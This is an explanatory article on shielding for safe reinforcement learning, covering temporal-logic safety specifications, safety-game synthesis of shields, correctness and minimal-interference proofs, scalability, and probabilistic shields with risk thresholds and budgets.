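# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with formally specified action constraints

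## What is a shield, and why does a learning agent need one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. A shield is a second program that sits between the agent and its surroundings and blocks any action that could lead to breaking a formal safety rule. Engineers usually compute the shield before learning starts, from a precise statement of the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and keep it in place during and after learning. Researchers have tried shields in computer games, robotics and autonomous driving. Unlike most other safety techniques for learning systems, shields offer a guarantee based on a mathematical proof, but the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate.

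### Learning by trial and error

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone flies over a city that the designers have divided into square cells. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, which here is the cell the drone occupies, and chooses an action: north, east, south or west. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high when things go well. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The agent keeps adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

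The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states *S* with a starting state, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P* and a reward function *R*. The value *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return, Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. In the drone example, a south-west wind makes outcomes uncertain. A drone that heads north from cell 4A reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where there is a building, with probability 1 − *p*.

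The agent does not know these probabilities at the start and has to learn what its actions do by taking them. Every reinforcement learning method therefore includes some exploration, in which the agent deliberately tries actions other than the ones that look best so far, often at random. Some of those actions will be harmful. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that the problem is worst for model-free methods, which build no model of the environment and learn only from experience. Such a learner must try many unsafe behaviours to learn that they are unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the stronger claim that algorithms that explore without restriction will inevitably select potentially harmful actions.

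This hardly matters in a simulator, where a crashed drone does no real damage, but it matters a great deal on real hardware or near people. The problem remains after training, because any single action may still be unsafe even if the policy does well on average.

### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest remedy is to subtract reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, so that it learns to avoid doing it. More refined versions automatically translate a logical formula into a reward scheme that trains the agent to minimise the risk of violating the formula. But the agent learns from a penalty only after it has done something unsafe, so this approach lowers risk after training and needs some further restriction to keep training itself safe, as Könighofer and colleagues note.

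Choosing the size of the penalty is also hard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot on a nine-by-nine grid. The robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without crashing into walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The researchers compared an ordinary learner, a learner with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a learner with a shield. Both unshielded learners received negative rewards for violations during training, and the one with large penalties never matched the top score of the other two. The penalties may have made the robot too cautious, though the experiment is small and does not settle the cause. It does show that a larger penalty is no substitute for preventing the unsafe action.

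Another remedy is to measure safety with a separate cost instead of including it in the reward. The agent must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit *d*. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which adds the cost to the objective as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost even if some individual runs exceed it. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on shields for environments with random outcomes, gives a small example with a limit of 0.5. The best policy within the limit chooses between two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, but one of the possible paths costs more. For the same reason, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026)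 observes, a limit on expected total cost does not ensure that each action is safe when the agent executes it. The limit also applies to the policy that training is supposed to produce, and the policies along the way may violate it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares shielding with cost-limit methods on ten simulated control tasks. It reports each method's safety probability, which is how often the method kept the system safe at the end of training. A Lagrangian method scored 0.91 when balancing a pole on a cart and zero on a road with a speed limit. Constrained Policy Optimization, another widely used method with a cost limit, scored between 0.90 and 1.00 across the ten tasks. The shielded agent scored 1.00 on all of them.

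The comparison is uneven because the shielded agent started with a trusted backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe, while the methods with cost limits started with neither. Safety also lowered returns in some tasks. When the cart had to move at a target speed, the shielded agent's average return was about 31, against 152 and 171 for the other two methods. Some violations also occurred under the shield early in training, before its learned model of the system had become accurate.

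A shield checks each action before the environment executes it, whereas penalties and cost limits influence what the agent learns to do. If the shield's model is correct, its protection does not depend on how well trained the agent is or how its neural network works. However, the designer must supply some knowledge of which actions are dangerous, and when, before the agent has tried them. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of the method, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

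### Stating what counts as safe

A computer can enforce a rule only if the rule has an exact meaning. A specification is a formal statement of which sequences of states and actions are acceptable, and most work on shields writes it in linear temporal logic, or LTL. The building blocks of LTL are atomic propositions, simple facts that are either true or false at a given time step, such as "the valve is open". A trace is a sequence that lists which of these facts hold at each step. LTL combines them with the usual connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

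| Operator | Name | When the formula holds at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following step |
| G φ | always | φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at this step or at some later one |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at this step or at some later one, and φ holds at every step before that |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. F φ is short for "true until φ", and G φ means that ¬φ never happens.

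Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the logic with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve, and its task is to learn how to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. One of the rules is

G (level < 100)

or, in plain words, "at every moment, there are fewer than 100 litres in the tank". Another rule limits wear on the valve:

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

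With time steps of one second, this means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it is still closed two and three seconds from now, so once the valve shuts, it stays shut for at least three seconds. Checking the water-level rule requires looking at only one moment at a time, but checking the valve rule requires some memory of what happened before.

Both rules are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave it its standard formal definition. A property is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it starts with a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning whose every infinite continuation also violates the property. A property is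 a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, even though it describes something good happening, because once 30 minutes pass without arrival, the violation cannot be undone. "The drone eventually reaches its target", written F target, is a liveness property, because the drone might still arrive however long it has wandered. Many requirements combine the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires that φ does not fail before ψ occurs, which is safety, and that ψ eventually occurs, which is liveness.

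Shields mostly enforce safety properties because a safety violation happens at an identifiable step, which makes it possible to define the last step at which the agent could still have avoided it. Liveness properties have no such last step. If a shield forces the drone towards its target now, it may be acting too early, since the agent might have gone there by itself a minute later. A shield can still keep the goal within reach, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can be enough to ensure arrival if the agent, while exploring, eventually tries every action the shield permits.

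### What goes into a shield, and where it stands

Besides the specification, a shield needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that usually has finitely many states. For the water tank, the abstraction states that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. It omits energy use, which the agent has to learn about but which doesn't affect overflow. The abstraction may be crude, but it has to allow for everything the real environment can do. If water could flow in at 3 litres a second, a shield designed for at most 2 might let the tank overflow.

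The remaining input is a labelling function, which translates the real state into the facts that the specification and the abstraction use. For the tank, it turns a sensor reading into a statement about the water level. For a self-driving car, it might turn position and heading into the fact that a wall is less than a certain distance away on the left.

An algorithm uses these inputs to work out in advance which actions are safe in which situations. An action is safe only if the agent can go on avoiding a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction. A shield therefore plans ahead, unlike a simple monitor, which checks the behaviour so far and reports a violation when it occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible, so a program that reacts only when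 the car goes over the edge is useless. A good shield also has minimal interference, which means that it forbids an action only when it could not otherwise rule out a violation under the abstraction, so an agent that chooses safe actions behaves as if there were no shield.

A shield can act at two points in the learning loop. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action. At each step, it reads the label of the current state and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several popular algorithms have versions that do.

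A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then passes that action on unchanged if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it is not. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then takes the highest-ranked safe action and goes outside the ranking only if every action in it is unsafe. A post-shield can be attached to almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, a poorly designed replacement rule can disrupt learning, because the environment then responds to an action the agent did not choose.

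### Origins

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied how a supervisor can keep a process within a set of legal event sequences. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, explains that the supervisor can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. The aim is to find the least restrictive supervisor that still keeps the process within the legal sequences. One of their examples is a maze in which the supervisor opens and closes doors so that a cat and a mouse never meet but can otherwise roam as freely as possible. The name "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis*, by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to a design too complex to verify in full. In its traffic-light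 example, the shield ensures, among other things, that two crossing roads never have green at once. The shield has to correct a wrong output immediately, since it can neither pause the system nor wait to see what comes next. Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and others applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, independently developed a related method for physical systems such as cars, in which a theorem prover establishes which control choices are safe and the agent learns among those for as long as reality matches the model.

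## How is a shield computed from a temporal-logic specification?

To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues translate the temporal-logic formula into an automaton and write the abstraction of the environment as a second automaton. They combine the two into a game between the agent and its environment. They then find the positions from which the agent can stay safe forever, and read off the actions that keep it in those positions.

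Their hot-water tank is small enough to follow through all five steps. As a reminder, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open and none while it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. Besides the rules that the level stays below 100 litres and that the valve, once shut, stays shut for at least three seconds, the full specification has a mirror image of each:

G (level > 0)

G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

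So the tank must not run dry either, and a newly opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds.

### Two automata

An automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one item at a time and moves between finitely many states. For a shield, each item pairs a label *l*, which describes the environment at that moment, with the agent's action *a*. The automaton starts in state *q*₀, and a transition function δ gives the next state based on the current state, the label and the action. A safety automaton marks a subset *F* of its set of states *Q* as safe, and a sequence satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves *F*.

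To enforce the valve rules, the automaton needs six states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. From "closed for one second", the action "close" leads to "closed for two seconds", while "open" leads to an error state that the automaton cannot leave. A reading of an empty or full tank also leads to the error state.

An engineer could draw the automaton for a formula this short by hand, but longer formulas need a program, which must first check that the formula is a safety property. This check is hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), so Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, use a simpler test. They push every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. If the resulting formula contains no "until" (and so no "eventually", which is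 a form of "until"), it is guaranteed to be a safety property. All four rules for the tank pass this test. Zhu and colleagues then build an automaton that recognises the bad prefixes, the finite beginnings of a run that violate the formula however the run continues, and turn it into the safety automaton.

*Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) describes a more direct method. The program first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. It then replaces this with a deterministic automaton, in which each state is the set of states the original could be in after reading the sequence so far.

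The abstraction becomes an automaton over the same pairs of labels and actions, with states *Q*ₘ, transition function δₘ and safe states *F*ₘ. Staying in *F*ₘ means that the environment has behaved as the abstraction allows, so "safe" has a different meaning here. Every sequence that the real environment can produce must keep the automaton in *F*ₘ, but the abstraction may also allow sequences that never happen.

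For the tank, such an automaton can track the water level in whole litres. If the level is 50, the next reading can be 50, 51 or 52 when the valve is open, and 49 or 50 when it is closed. Any other reading contradicts the model and sends the automaton to its own error state. The automaton records which readings are possible but contains no probabilities.

### The product game

The next step runs both automata side by side. A state of the combined system is a pair, with one state from each automaton:

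*G* = *Q* × *Q*ₘ

Both automata read the same label and action, so the combined transition function Δ updates each half of the pair separately:

Δ((*q*, *q*ₘ), *l*, *a*) = (δ(*q*, *l*, *a*), δₘ(*q*ₘ, *l*, *a*))

This system becomes a safety game once two players control it. In each round, the environment player picks a label and the agent player answers with an action. The agent wins if the play stays in safe states forever. The environment player models the worst case, so a strategy that wins whatever labels the environment picks also works for a real water tank, whose labels aren't chosen to make the agent lose.

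The safe states of the game are

(*F* × *Q*ₘ) ∪ (*Q* × (*Q*ₘ \ *F*ₘ))

so a state is safe if the specification automaton is in a safe state or if the abstraction automaton is not. The second case looks odd, because it counts some rule violations as wins for the agent. It covers plays in which the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. Without it, the environment player could win by cheating, for instance by adding 50 litres in one second, and no shield could exist for the tank at all. The price is that the shield promises nothing once the real environment departs from the abstraction.

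Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such states into a single "paradise" state, from which the agent always wins, and all states that violate the specification into a single error state. Their game for the tank has 602 states, about as many as one would expect from six valve states and roughly 100 water levels.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Avoiding the error state for one more step is not enough, because the agent may already be in a position from which it cannot avoid the error later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such states dangerous. An algorithm finds them by starting from the unsafe states and working backwards:

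*D*₀ = the unsafe states

*D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∪ {*g* : for some label *l*, every action *a* gives Δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *D*ᵢ}

Each round adds to the dangerous set every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to avoid the set. The set can only grow and the game is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. The set is then a fixpoint *D*, which contains every dangerous state. The remaining states form the winning region, *W* = *G* \ *D*.

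In the delivery-drone example, the agent moves first and then the wind blows, so a cell is dangerous if every action can be followed by a harmful gust. Cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B whether the drone heads north or east. Further rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then in three.

The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph, because a program can do it by handling each transition only once. For each state and label, the program keeps count of the actions it has not yet ruled out. When it finds that a state is dangerous, it follows the transitions into that state backwards and lowers the counts at the states where they start. A state joins the dangerous set as soon as one of its counts reaches zero.

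If the starting state turns out to be dangerous, no shield exists for this specification and abstraction, and the designer has to relax the rules or supply a more precise model. Otherwise the last step is to read off the safe actions:

λ(*g*, *l*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : Δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}

At runtime, a pre-shield stores the current game state *g*, reads the label *l*, passes the list λ(*g*, *l*) to the agent, and updates *g* after the agent chooses an action. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action against the same winning region.

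### The water tank by hand

Simple arithmetic gives the main limits for the tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which adds 6 litres in the worst case, when 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out. Opening at 93 litres can therefore raise the level to 99, which is still allowed, but opening at 94 can raise it to 100. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can flow out in that time. Closing at 4 litres leaves at least 1, but closing at 3 can empty the tank. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4, the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

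This assumes that the agent can still stay safe when the three seconds are over. The assumption holds because the agent can close the valve at 99 litres, after which the level cannot rise, and open it at 1 litre, after which the level cannot fall because at least as much water flows in as out.

The backward computation gives the same limits without anyone having to think of the argument. It is easiest to do by hand if the state includes the current level, so that the agent picks a valve setting and the level then changes. With levels in whole litres, the safe levels are 1 to 99.

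In round one, a state is dangerous if the valve has to keep its setting and the water level could break a rule in the next second. These states are 98 and 99 litres if the valve opened one or two seconds ago, and 1 litre if it closed one or two seconds ago. Round two adds 96 and 97 litres with the valve open for one second, because a second later the tank could hold 98 or 99 litres while the valve still has to stay open. It also adds 2 litres with the valve closed for one second. Round three adds no states. Apart from the error state, only nine states are dangerous, and in all of them the valve has changed too recently to change again.

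Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the shield gives the agent these options:

| Valve now | Level in litres | Settings the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | open |
| closed | 2 to 93 | open or closed |
| closed | 94 to 99 | closed |
| open | 1 to 3 | open |
| open | 4 to 97 | open or closed |
| open | 98 to 99 | closed |

Over most of the range, the shield leaves the agent free to look for the setting that saves the most energy.

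A monitor that looks only one second ahead would not work here. Suppose that the valve is closed and the tank holds 97 litres. The monitor would allow the agent to open the valve, because the level can reach at most 99 within the next second. But if the level does reach 99, closing the valve breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open may make the tank overflow. The monitor would detect the problem one second too late. Looking three seconds ahead would be enough for this tank, but a heavier valve or a faster inflow might require looking further ahead. The backward computation continues for as many rounds as the problem requires, so nobody has to guess how far ahead to look.

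### Why the shield is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield built this way never violates the specification and always has at least one action to choose from.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the play. The starting state is in the winning region *W*. Suppose the current state *g* is also in *W*, and the environment produces some label *l*. At least one action must then lead to a state in *W*, because otherwise the backward computation would have added *g* to the dangerous states. So the list λ(*g*, *l*) is never empty. Every action on it leads to a state in *W*, so the same argument applies at every later step.

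The play therefore never reaches the error state as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. This satisfies the whole specification, because every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, which would have sent the automaton to its error state.

### Why it blocks no more than it must

The second guarantee is minimal interference. Correctness alone is easy to achieve, since a shield could copy one safe controller and overrule every other choice, but the agent could then learn nothing.

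To prove it, suppose the shield blocks an action *a*. Then *a* leads to a dangerous state, from which the environment player can force a violation within finitely many steps, using only moves that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct another environment, in which every move that the abstraction allows has positive probability. This environment fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so it could be the real one. If the agent took *a* there, a violation would have positive probability whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed *a* therefore could not guarantee safety.

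Like correctness, this guarantee is relative to the abstraction, so the shield can block actions that would have caused no harm. If users of the tank always drew 0.8 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to at most 97.6, but the shield would still forbid it because the abstraction allows for an outflow of zero. A cruder abstraction makes the shield more restrictive, and the proof does not rule this out.

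Cano Córdoba (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, defines minimal interference independently of any particular algorithm. A shield interferes with an agent in a situation if it forbids something the agent might have done there. A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, it interferes only where every other correct shield would also interfere. Cano Córdoba proves that at most one minimal pre-shield can exist, and that it never interferes with an agent that already satisfies the specification. In a safety game that the agent can win, the minimal pre-shield exists and allows every action leading back into the winning region. Minimal post-shields can differ only in the action they substitute for an unsafe one.

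For specifications that are not safety properties, a minimal shield may not exist. Cano Córdoba gives a simple example of this difficulty with liveness properties, in which there are two actions, *a* and *b*, and the agent must choose *a* at least once. If the agent keeps choosing *b*, a correct shield must eventually replace *b* with *a*, say at step 10. But an agent that planned to choose *b* ten times and then *a* would have met the requirement unaided, so the shield interfered needlessly. If the shield waits until step 11, it interferes needlessly with an agent that planned to choose *a* at step 12, and the same problem arises however long it waits.

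The definition also gives every intervention equal weight, so replacing a gentle turn with a slightly gentler one counts the same as forcing an emergency stop. A designer who cares about the difference has to assign penalties to interventions and minimise those instead.

### How large the game becomes

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on a desktop computer, and the shield for the nine-by-nine grid with bombs in 2 seconds. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game, so it is fast only if the game is small, and the game can grow very quickly.

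The specification is one source of growth, because the number of states in the safety automaton is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* notes that no translation can avoid this. Practical rules are usually far from the worst case, but even for simple rules, the state counts multiply when the rules apply to many components. One valve with a three-second rule needs six states, so ten such valves need 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, before counting the states of the abstraction. Zhu and colleagues point out that the number of transitions also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe labels and actions.

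A rule that concerns only the present moment, such as "never touch a wall", requires no memory. Its automaton therefore has one state plus the error state, and the game is about as large as the abstraction.

Each feature added to the abstraction likewise multiplies the number of states by the number of values the feature can take. The most effective way to limit this growth is to leave out features that do not affect safety, as the tank's abstraction leaves out energy use. A shield can then be feasible to compute even when the best policy for the whole task is not. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

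The tools most people can use are more limited. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes a shield once, before training, and connects it to standard reinforcement learning software. Pranger and Könighofer write that the library is restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state of the model individually.

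They plan to add symbolic methods, which describe whole sets of states with one compact formula instead of listing each state. Zhu and colleagues did this for safety games with binary decision diagrams, a compressed representation of true-or-false functions. Their symbolic program performed best overall against two general synthesis tools, while their version that listed states individually beat those tools only on small formulas. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) instead splits the model into connected submodels and computes their shields in parallel, which made synthesis more efficient without weakening the shield.

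### Computing the shield while the agent runs

A shield computed in advance covers every situation the model allows, including many the agent will never meet. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that computes the shield while the agent runs, and only for situations it could soon face. The method suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. For example, a robot that has entered a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the other end. While it travels, the program works out which situations it could face on arrival, given everything the other robots might do in the meantime. The program then builds a small model of the next few steps from those situations, rates the risk of each option, and blocks those that are too risky compared with the safest one.

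Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the shield had to keep one snake from colliding with the other. They timed 200 computations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. Beyond that, the time grew exponentially, reaching minutes in the worst cases near 30 steps. For comparison, they cite an earlier shield for a similar game on a map of similar size, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute in advance. The comparison is rough because the games differed, but the gap is very large.

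The length of the snakes had little effect on computing time, even though the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. The method explores only the positions that can follow from the current one, so it never has to list every possible position.

The online method looks only a limited number of steps ahead. A winning region guarantees that the agent can stay safe forever, whereas a 15-step computation can approve a move that makes a collision unavoidable at step 20. In Snake, 15 steps were enough, and the shielded snake lost no games to collisions during training. Where a mistake takes longer to show its effects, the designer has to look further ahead, and each additional step takes more computation than the last.

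## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random?

A safety game treats a move that the environment makes once in a million steps the same as one it makes every other step. This is fine for the water tank if its valve always works. But suppose the valve sticks for one second in every thousand, on average. The environment player could then keep it stuck open until the tank overflowed, or stuck closed until the tank ran dry, so every state would be dangerous and no shield would exist.

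*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause disasters when they do. A model that ignores these failures is too optimistic, while one that allows them at any time is too pessimistic to be useful. As a compromise, the model can give each failure a probability, and the shield need only keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state low. The model is then a Markov decision process instead of a game.

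Such a shield usually looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, the horizon *h*, because small risks accumulate. If every step carries an unavoidable failure probability of 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is about 2% over 20 steps, 63% over 1,000 steps and almost 100% over 10,000 steps. With no time limit, failure would be certain whatever the agent did, so a shield with any risk limit below 100% would forbid every action. The designer can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, also favour a short horizon because errors in the model add up over time and because it leaves fewer states to analyse. An unlimited horizon still makes sense if the danger eventually ends, for instance once a robot has crossed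 a bridge.

### Computing the smallest possible risk

Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from state *s* within *h* steps. If *s* is unsafe, this probability is 1. If *s* is any other state and no steps remain, it is 0. In all other cases,

*x*(*s*, *h*) = minₐ Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′, *h* − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The sum by itself, before taking the minimum, is the risk of action *a*. It is the probability of a violation if the agent takes *a* now and then acts as safely as possible.

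A program computes these values by dynamic programming, solving the problem for zero steps, then using the results to solve it for one step, and so on up to *h*. The running time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

In the delivery-drone example, heading east from cell 4A always ends in a building, so its risk is 1. Heading north leads to cell 4B with probability *p* and into a building with probability 1 − *p*, so its risk is (1 − *p*) + *p* · *x*(4B, *h* − 1). If *p* is 0.95, the risk is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the risk remaining at 4B. The worst-case analysis treated both moves as equally bad, but heading north is far safer once probabilities are included.

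Jansen and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They left the dots out of the safety model, which cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², and used a horizon of 10 steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, but the shield raised its score.

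Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. To save time, they also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent, which may have contributed to the problem. The best way to evade one ghost may lead towards another, so the combined risk estimate can be too low.

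### Two kinds of threshold

The shield now has to decide how much risk is too much, and the two main definitions differ here. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an absolute threshold ε, so the shield allows an action if

risk ≤ ε

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Their shield allows an action if

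δ · risk ≤ smallest risk in this state

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

The two rules can give opposite answers, as these three states with two actions each show:

| Risk of the safer action | Risk of the other action | Allowed with ε = 0.10 | Allowed with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | both | only the safer |
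| 0.02 | 0.05 | both | only the safer |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | neither | both |

An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action, so the designer has to add a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but if some action has no risk, it forbids every action with any risk, however small, unless δ is 0. It can also be very lenient when even the safest action is risky.

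### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Suppose that a mission lasts four steps and that the probability of failure must not exceed 0.10. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which never fails, and action B, which fails with probability 0.06. The risk of B at the first step is 0.06, because the agent could choose A at every later step. This is below 0.10, so a shield with an absolute threshold allows B. If nothing goes wrong, the second step presents the same choice with the same risk, and the shield allows B again. An agent that chooses B all four times fails with probability

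1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22

or more than twice the limit. Even two B's are too many, since 1 − 0.94² is about 0.116.

The risk calculation assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing makes the agent do so. It also restarts at every step, without counting the risks the agent has already survived. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem, using a similar example, but still prefers the per-step rule because it allows any action after which the agent can still stay within the limit.

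A relative threshold has the same problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three steps, the last of which fails with probability 0.10 whatever the agent does. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that also fails with probability 0.10. Taking the risky action once raises the total risk from 0.10 to 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this because half of 0.19 is less than 0.10, the lowest achievable risk. It allows the risky action at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action both times fails with probability 0.271.

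The problem also appears in larger tasks. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed amount above the smallest possible risk. In a power-management task where the limit was 0.01, one agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479 both with this shield and with no shield.

The shield could assume the worst about the agent's later choices instead of the best, but Jansen and colleagues point out that this can leave the agent with no allowed action. In the four-step mission, even A would be too risky at the first step, because three B's could follow it, with a combined failure probability of about 0.17. The shield would therefore block both actions, although an agent that always chose A would never fail.

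### Carrying a budget forward

A better solution is to track how much risk the agent may still take. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a number *q* to each state, which is the highest probability of a future violation still allowed. A follow-up paper, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls *q* the violation budget. It starts at the limit for the whole run.

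At each step, the agent chooses an action *a* and also assigns a budget *b*(*s*′) to every state *s*′ that could come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *b*(*s*′) ≤ *q*

*b*(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′) for every possible next state *s*′

Here β(*s*′) is the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s*′. The first condition prevents the agent from assigning more budget, on average, than it has. The second prevents it from assigning a state so little budget that no policy could stay within it. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because the violation has already happened.

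In the four-step mission, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. If it chooses B, the budget *b* for the next step must satisfy

0.06 · 1 + 0.94 · *b* ≤ 0.10

so *b* is at most 0.04/0.94, or about 0.043. This is slightly more than 0.04 because only 94% of runs get that far. A second B would need a budget of at least 0.06, so the shield blocks it. Choosing A costs nothing and leaves the budget unchanged, which means that the agent can save its one B for whichever step it likes.

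Strictly speaking, the shield only prevents the agent from choosing the second B with certainty. The conditions apply to the agent's action probabilities, so it could still pick B with probability up to about 0.71 and A otherwise. Picking B with that maximum probability would use up the remaining budget and bring the total risk to exactly 0.10.

The agent can also divide the budget unevenly. Suppose a robot is equally likely to end up in either of two rooms, and only the first contains anything worth a risk. If the robot can avoid all risk in the second room, it can assign 0.20 to the first room and 0 to the second with a budget of 0.10, because the average is still 0.10.

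We can prove by induction on the number of steps *n* that the total risk stays within the limit. The claim is that from a state with budget *q*, the probability of a violation within *n* steps is at most *q*. This holds for *n* = 0 because the probability is 0 unless the state is unsafe, and an unsafe state has a budget of 1. If the claim holds for *n* steps, then the probability of a violation within *n* + 1 steps is at most the average of the next states' budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below *q*. Because the bound holds for every *n*, it also holds over an unlimited horizon.

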